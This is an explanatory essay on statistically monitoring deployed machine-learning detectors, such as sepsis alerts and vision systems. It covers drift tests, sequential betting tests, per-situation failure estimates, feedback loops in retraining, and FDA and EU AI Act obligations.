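Alarms are easy to count, but the count is a poor measure of missed threats. In the first section's worked example, the monitor raises 1,089 alarms per 100,000 cases. If it stopped detecting threats altogether, it would still raise the 999 false ones. The count varies by about 33 either way by chance, so an attentive operator might notice the drop of 90. But if there were 10 threats per 100,000 cases instead of 100, the same failure would only lower the count from 1,009 to 1,000, which an operator couldn't distinguish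 from chance variation.

A fall in alarms can look like an improvement even when the monitor is missing more threats. As the Android malware detector's miss rate rose to 64%, it also raised fewer false alarms. Large jumps in alarms, like the surge in sepsis alerts that nurses at Michigan noticed at the start of the pandemic, are still worth investigating.

### How SafeML compares inputs with the training data

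The SafeML method checks whether the inputs a model now receives still look like its training data. It measures the distance between the two sets of data, then calculates how often chance would produce a distance that large.

One common measure is the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far, on average, the readings in one set would have to move to match the other. Suppose three past patients had heart rates of 70, 80 and 90, and three recent ones have 75, 90 and 105. Pairing them in order gives differences of 5, 10 and 15, and the distance is their average, 10. To judge whether 10 is unusual, the software draws, say, 1,000 random samples of the same size from the training data and measures each one's distance from the full training set. If only four are at least as far away as the recent patients, the p-value is 0.4%.

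Arshadizadeh and colleagues use SafeML in a simulated platoon, a line of self-driving vehicles that follow a human-driven one. A neural network reads the speed-limit signs, and SafeML compares each camera image with the training images separately in red, green and blue. Under the paper's formula, SafeML flags an image as unreliable if the smallest of the three p-values is 1% or less. The accompanying text contradicts this by requiring all three colours to deviate. If the three tests were independent, the formula would flag about 3% of ordinary images. The true figure is probably lower, since the three colours in a photograph tend to vary together.

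The flag then goes into a Bayesian network, a model for combining probabilities, along with the vehicle's speed, its distance from the vehicle ahead and the quality of its sensors. A flagged sign makes the network more likely to select a fallback mode even when speed and distance look fine.

With enough data, even a tiny change can produce a small p-value. If heart rates have a standard deviation of 15 beats per minute, a shift of half a beat per minute in the average is too small to detect in three patients but is more than three standard errors from normal in 10,000. A big hospital could get a warning every day about differences too small to affect anybody's care.

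### Changed inputs without more errors, and the reverse

*From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) reviews 94 studies of how operators monitor machine learning. It describes a website whose software predicts which customers will leave. A sudden drop in visits from younger users sets off a warning, but the statistics look the same for three possible causes that require different responses. The engineers should wait if a marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers has temporarily skewed the traffic, retrain the model if a competitor's sale has changed how young people shop, or repair the software that delivers the data if someone has changed the data's format and corrupted it.

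Similarly, if a school gives every student a lighter laptop, the readings from the scanner at its door change for everyone, and the error rates may well improve.

Concept drift can also increase errors while the inputs look unchanged, for example if a new strain of bacteria makes a mild fever more dangerous than before. Changes in rare threats are even harder to notice. If one case in 1,000 is a threat, and every threat is replaced overnight by a kind the monitor can't recognise, the other 99.9% of inputs are unchanged. Comparing all inputs with the training data would almost certainly not reveal the problem.

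A warning is easier to interpret when staff know what else has changed. A hospital that logs new thermometers, new wards and software updates can check the log before it retrains a model. Leest and colleagues report that engineers often set the rules for warnings by their own judgement and record them only in chat messages or personal notes, so other teams can't reuse them.

### Testing by betting

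Confirmed errors avoid these ambiguities, but checking them repeatedly raises the chance of a false warning. An ordinary statistical test's 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single look at the data. With twenty independent looks, the chance of at least one false warning is 64%, and staff who watch a monitor for years will look far more often than that.

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, solve this with a method called testing by betting. Imagine a gambler who bets that the monitor misses more threats than the hospital tolerates. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1, and after each checked threat the software updates it:

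new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ(L − α))

Here L is 1 if the monitor missed the threat and 0 if it caught it, α is the tolerated miss rate, and λ is the stake, which must be at least 0 and less than 1/α. With α = 5% and λ = 5, a miss multiplies the gambler's wealth by 5.75 and a catch multiplies it by 0.75. If the true miss rate is exactly 5%, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 5.75 + 0.95 × 0.75 = 1, so the bet is fair. If the true miss rate is lower, the gambler should expect to lose.

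The software issues a warning when the wealth reaches 1/δ, where δ is the tolerated chance of a false warning. For δ = 5%, that is 20. A gambler who starts with 1 in a fair game and stops on reaching 20 has an expected wealth of at most 1. If the chance of reaching 20 were above 5%, those wins alone would push the expected wealth above 1. So the chance of ever issuing a false warning is at most 5%, however long the test runs and however often staff look at it. This holds however the cases change, provided the chance of missing the next threat never exceeds 5%.

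If the true miss rate is 20%, the logarithm of the wealth grows by an average of 0.2 × ln 5.75 + 0.8 × ln 0.75, or about 0.12, per threat. The logarithm of 20 is about 3, so a warning takes about 25 confirmed threats. Individual runs vary a lot. Two misses among the first three threats would trigger the warning, while a lucky streak of catches would delay it.

Tufts had 1,049 hospitalisations with sepsis in eleven weeks, so a hospital group of that size would see 25 in about two days, plus the time it takes to confirm them. A school that learns of five weapons a year would need five years to reach 25.

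The stake determines which failures the test can find. The table gives the approximate number of threats before a warning when α and δ are both 5%.

| True miss rate | Stake of 5 | Stake of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Usually no warning | 145 |
| 20% | 25 | 32 |
| 40% | 6 | 13 |

With a stake of 5, the wealth tends to shrink whenever the true miss rate is below about 14%, because the gambler's losses on the many catches exceed the winnings from the occasional misses. A monitor that missed twice as many threats as the hospital tolerates could therefore run for years without a warning, though a smaller stake would eventually produce one.

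A good record also delays the warning. Suppose the monitor misses two of its first 40 threats, exactly the tolerated 5%. With a stake of 5, the wealth falls to about 0.0006. If the miss rate then jumps to 20%, it takes about 87 more threats for the wealth to reach 20. Timans and colleagues reduce this delay by choosing a new stake before each result, based on the record so far. When the recorded error rate is below the tolerated one, the stake is zero and the wealth does not change. The guarantee still holds because each stake depends only on earlier results.

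The test can't correct a biased record. If staff confirm every catch but discover only one miss in ten, a monitor with a true miss rate of 20% will have a recorded rate of about 2.4%. That is below the tolerated 5%, so a warning is unlikely however many threats occur.

### How the betting test did in experiments

Timans and colleagues compared the test with the obvious alternative of issuing a warning when the recent error rate goes above the limit. They tried both on photographs mixed with a growing share of unfamiliar images, on satellite images of land use that changed over the years, and on readings from naval gas turbines as the equipment wore out. They set the limits at a 10% error rate and a 10% chance of a false warning, and repeated each experiment 50 times for about 100 thresholds. The table shows the results when both methods used the 50 most recent cases and received one new case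 at a time.

| | Recent error rate: average delay | Thresholds with too many false warnings | Betting test: average delay | Thresholds with too many false warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 77 cases | 71% | 349 cases | 0% |
| Satellite images | 101 cases | 6% | 239 cases | 0% |
| Naval turbines | 146 cases | 9% | 394 cases | 0% |

The simple method was much faster, though the averages overstate its speed because a premature warning counts as a negative delay. It was too unreliable to use at most thresholds in the photograph experiment. The betting test took two to five times as long but stayed within its limit throughout.

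The running error rate did better with more data per step. With 50 photographs at each step, none of its thresholds gave too many false warnings, and its average delay was 74 steps, compared with 131 for the betting test. A hospital with plenty of confirmed cases may therefore do well enough with a running error rate, although it would have no guarantee. With ten images per step, the betting test was faster when the researchers switched abruptly to unfamiliar images, taking 27 steps compared with 38 for the running error rate.

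In all of these experiments, the true answer arrived straight after each prediction, so the delays in real use would be longer.

An operator who wants earlier warnings has to accept more false ones. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of test to robots and other automated systems. The systems' designers train a function that scores how close the system is to danger. If the function is sound, the score should not rise on average from one step to the next, and the test bets that it will. One variant requires less wealth for a warning at the start of a run. In a 400-step run, starting this threshold at about 7.4 instead of 20 raises the guaranteed limit on false warnings from 5% to nearly 14%.

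The limit also applies to each run separately, since the wealth goes back to 1 every time. A hospital that restarted its test every quarter would have 20 runs in five years. To keep the total risk over those runs at 5%, it could allow each run a 0.25% risk, which means waiting until the wealth reaches 400. With the stake of 5 and the 20% miss rate from before, a warning would then take about 50 threats instead of 25.

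### Failures that an average hides

All of this assumes one miss rate for the whole monitor. A single rate can be misleading, as Herd and colleagues show with CUBICS, which estimates a failure rate for each situation separately. They tested software that detects people in images from vehicle cameras.

| Situation | People in the images | Detected | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All situations | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65% |
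| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65% |
| Rain, night | 375 | 218 | 58% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 25% |

Someone watching only the overall rate would not notice the software's trouble in fog, because detecting all 22 of those people would have raised it by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

The software detected five of the 22 people in fog, which is 23%, but the method reports 25% because it starts each situation with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. This stops it from drawing firm conclusions from very little data. For example, the test images contained only one truck in fog at night. The software missed it, and the method estimated a detection rate of 33% instead of zero. The true rate for people in fog could be between about 8% and 45%, and the range would be wider still if the 22 people came from only a few images. The estimated rate is low enough to justify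 keeping the software out of fog until someone has collected more data.

A vehicle may not be able to identify its situation with certainty. If it puts the probability of rain at 80%, each failure adds 0.8 to the failure count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather. When Herd and colleagues deliberately assigned some clear-day results to foggy dawns, the estimate for fog rose noticeably because there was too little real fog data to outweigh them.

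The method is less suited to detecting a sudden decline because it never gives old evidence less weight. Suppose a monitor has caught 900 of 1,000 threats and then misses half of the next 100. The estimate falls only from 90% to 86%. A betting test started when the decline began, with a tolerated miss rate of 10% and a stake of 5, would typically need about six of those threats to give a warning. But if a hospital ran a separate test for each of eight situations, each with a 5% limit on the chance of a false warning, the chance of at least one false warning could be as high as 40%.

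Dividing the data also leaves less of it for each estimate. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 situations, which would average 24 people each, even in a dataset of this size. The method also gives no estimate for situations that nobody thought to define.

### The regress argument

A sceptic could object that none of this solves the original problem. A hospital uses a monitor because it can't watch every patient, and checks the monitor because it can't fully trust it. The check has its own misses and false alarms, so it would need a check too, and so would every check after it.

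A program that checks the images given to an AI model can itself miss problems and raise false alarms. *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models* (Kaakai and Raffi, 2023) describes software that inspects welds on car axles in a Renault factory. A second program looks for blurred, dark or overexposed images, on which the inspection software is less accurate. In an independent laboratory's test on 11,000 images, the second program caught between 90% and 100% of the badly degraded ones, depending on the image defect, but 21% to 32% of its warnings were about images with little or nothing wrong.

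Those figures also measure only whether the program recognises a bad picture. If the inspection software misjudges a weld in a sharp, well-lit picture, the check won't catch the error. Cao and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in the robot test. It looks for evidence that the danger score has stopped behaving as it should, so a robot can move towards danger without a warning while the score is still behaving correctly.

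A check doesn't have to be perfect to be useful, and this is the best reply to the argument that every check needs another check behind it. A check helps to the extent that it fails on different occasions from the monitor. Suppose a monitor has a 10% chance of failing in a given year and a check overlooks one failure in five. If the two fail independently, the chance of an unnoticed failure that year is 2%. A second independent check of the same quality lowers it to 0.4%, and a third to 0.08%. A hospital using the monitor can stop adding checks when the remaining risk is smaller than the cost of another check.

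Shared causes limit how much extra checks can reduce the risk of an unnoticed failure. If one failure in ten comes from something that also defeats every check, such as corrupted patient records, that risk can't fall below 1%, however many checks the hospital adds. Each check also adds false warnings. If three independent checks each have a 5% chance of giving a false warning in a year, the chance of at least one false warning that year is 14%.

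One of Kaakai and Raffi's design principles is that a check should share no dangerous cause of failure with the AI it watches. Their own check only partly meets this principle, because it examines the same pictures as the inspection software. A camera knocked out of position could still take sharp, well-lit pictures of the wrong part of the axle. For a sepsis monitor, a monthly review of randomly chosen patient charts is probably a better second check than another model fed by the same records, though slower.

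The betting test's limit on false warnings is a mathematical result, so no further monitor is needed to check it. The test's ability to detect a real failure still depends on the people who confirm the threats.

### What to do after a warning

The right response depends on the cause, which the warning seldom reveals. If the data feed is broken, the operator should repair it first, because retraining on corrupted records would build the fault into the next model.

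If a monitor fails only on cases it can recognise as unusual, it can abstain on those and leave them to a person while it still scores the rest. COMPOSER, for example, abstains on unfamiliar patients.

If the problem is more general, the operator can fall back on a simpler rule or on people. In the simulated platoon, a vehicle whose sign reader is no longer reliable switches to adaptive cruise control, which keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead without reading signs. Cao and colleagues also attached a preset intervention to their warnings, which reduced unsafe runs by a robot that acts on images and spoken or written instructions.

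Switching to a fallback on a false warning does harm if the fallback makes more errors than the working monitor. Suppose a monitor normally catches 90% of threats but only 30% when it is failing, and the fallback is a simple rule that always catches 60%. Switching gains 30 percentage points if the warning is right and loses 30 if it is wrong, so it helps only if more than half of the warnings are right. If monitors rarely fail, most warnings will be false unless the false-warning rate is very low, just as most alarms are false when threats are rare.

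Recalibration means adjusting the scores or the threshold without changing the model. It works when the monitor still ranks cases in the right order but its scores have become too high or too low, as happens when threats become rarer. It won't help much if threats and harmless cases have become harder to tell apart.

In that case the developer has to retrain the model, and examples of the new problem may be scarce. If the model misses 20% of threats and a betting test issues a warning after 25 threats, the test has found about five misses. That is enough to show that something is wrong, but hardly enough to retrain the model. The operator may need to use the fallback for months while collecting more examples.

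Withdrawing a monitor is a last resort, but it is sensible when the monitor does more harm than having none. Michigan paused its sepsis alerts, and the school at Hempfield went back to its old detectors. Hospitals have little research to guide these decisions. Naveed and colleagues cite an earlier review that found little evidence or practical guidance on monitoring the performance of AI in healthcare.

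### How retraining can entrench misses

Retraining can make a monitor worse if the new training data come from its own alarms. Suppose 400 patients have an unusual combination of readings, and 40 of them have sepsis, so the true risk is 10%. The monitor raises alarms on 80 of the 400, including 8 of the 40 with sepsis. Staff examine those 80 patients and confirm the 8 cases. Nobody diagnoses the other 32 patients with sepsis, and the hospital's records list them as not having it.

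In those records, the risk for patients with these readings is 8 in 400, or 2%. If the hospital retrains the model on these records and keeps an alarm threshold of 5%, the new model will raise no alarms for these patients. Nobody will then confirm their cases, and the next set of records will show a risk of zero. Sensitivity for this group will have fallen from 20% to zero, but the records will show no misses.

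Testing the new model on the same records before launch won't reveal the problem, because the 32 missed patients count as harmless in those records too. The model would appear to have improved, with 72 fewer false alarms and only 8 fewer catches.

Staff can break the cycle by also testing a random one in ten of the 320 patients without an alarm, which should find about three with sepsis. The developer can then give each audited patient ten times the weight in training, to represent the nine others who weren't tested. The estimated risk for this group is then about 10% on average, which makes the retrained model more likely to raise alarms for them. With so few cases, a single audit's estimate could be far from the true risk, so the hospital would have to keep auditing after each new version.

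### Duties in the United States and the European Union

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration regulates medical software that counts as a device. A manufacturer that wants to retrain such software after approval can ask the agency to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the product. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and what risks they bring. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application each time, but a significant change outside the plan generally needs one.

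The plan is optional, and how much it protects patients depends on its tests. A plan that allowed any new version with equal or better sensitivity on the hospital's own records could let through a model like the one above. A safer plan would require test cases from a random audit and set in advance the result at which the manufacturer must go back to the old version.

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a plan for monitoring them after sale, in proportion to their risks. Providers must actively collect and analyse data on how a system performs throughout its life, to check that it still complies with the Act. This duty doesn't cover sensitive operational data held by law enforcement authorities that use such systems, so providers may learn less about some of the most worrying systems than about others. Providers must also report serious incidents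 to the authorities.

The article doesn't specify which signals a provider should watch or how large a rise in misses should prompt action. A provider could probably comply by tracking inputs and alarm counts, with few confirmed errors, if it can argue that this is proportionate.

These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk in themselves, such as assessing eligibility for welfare benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, including many medical devices.
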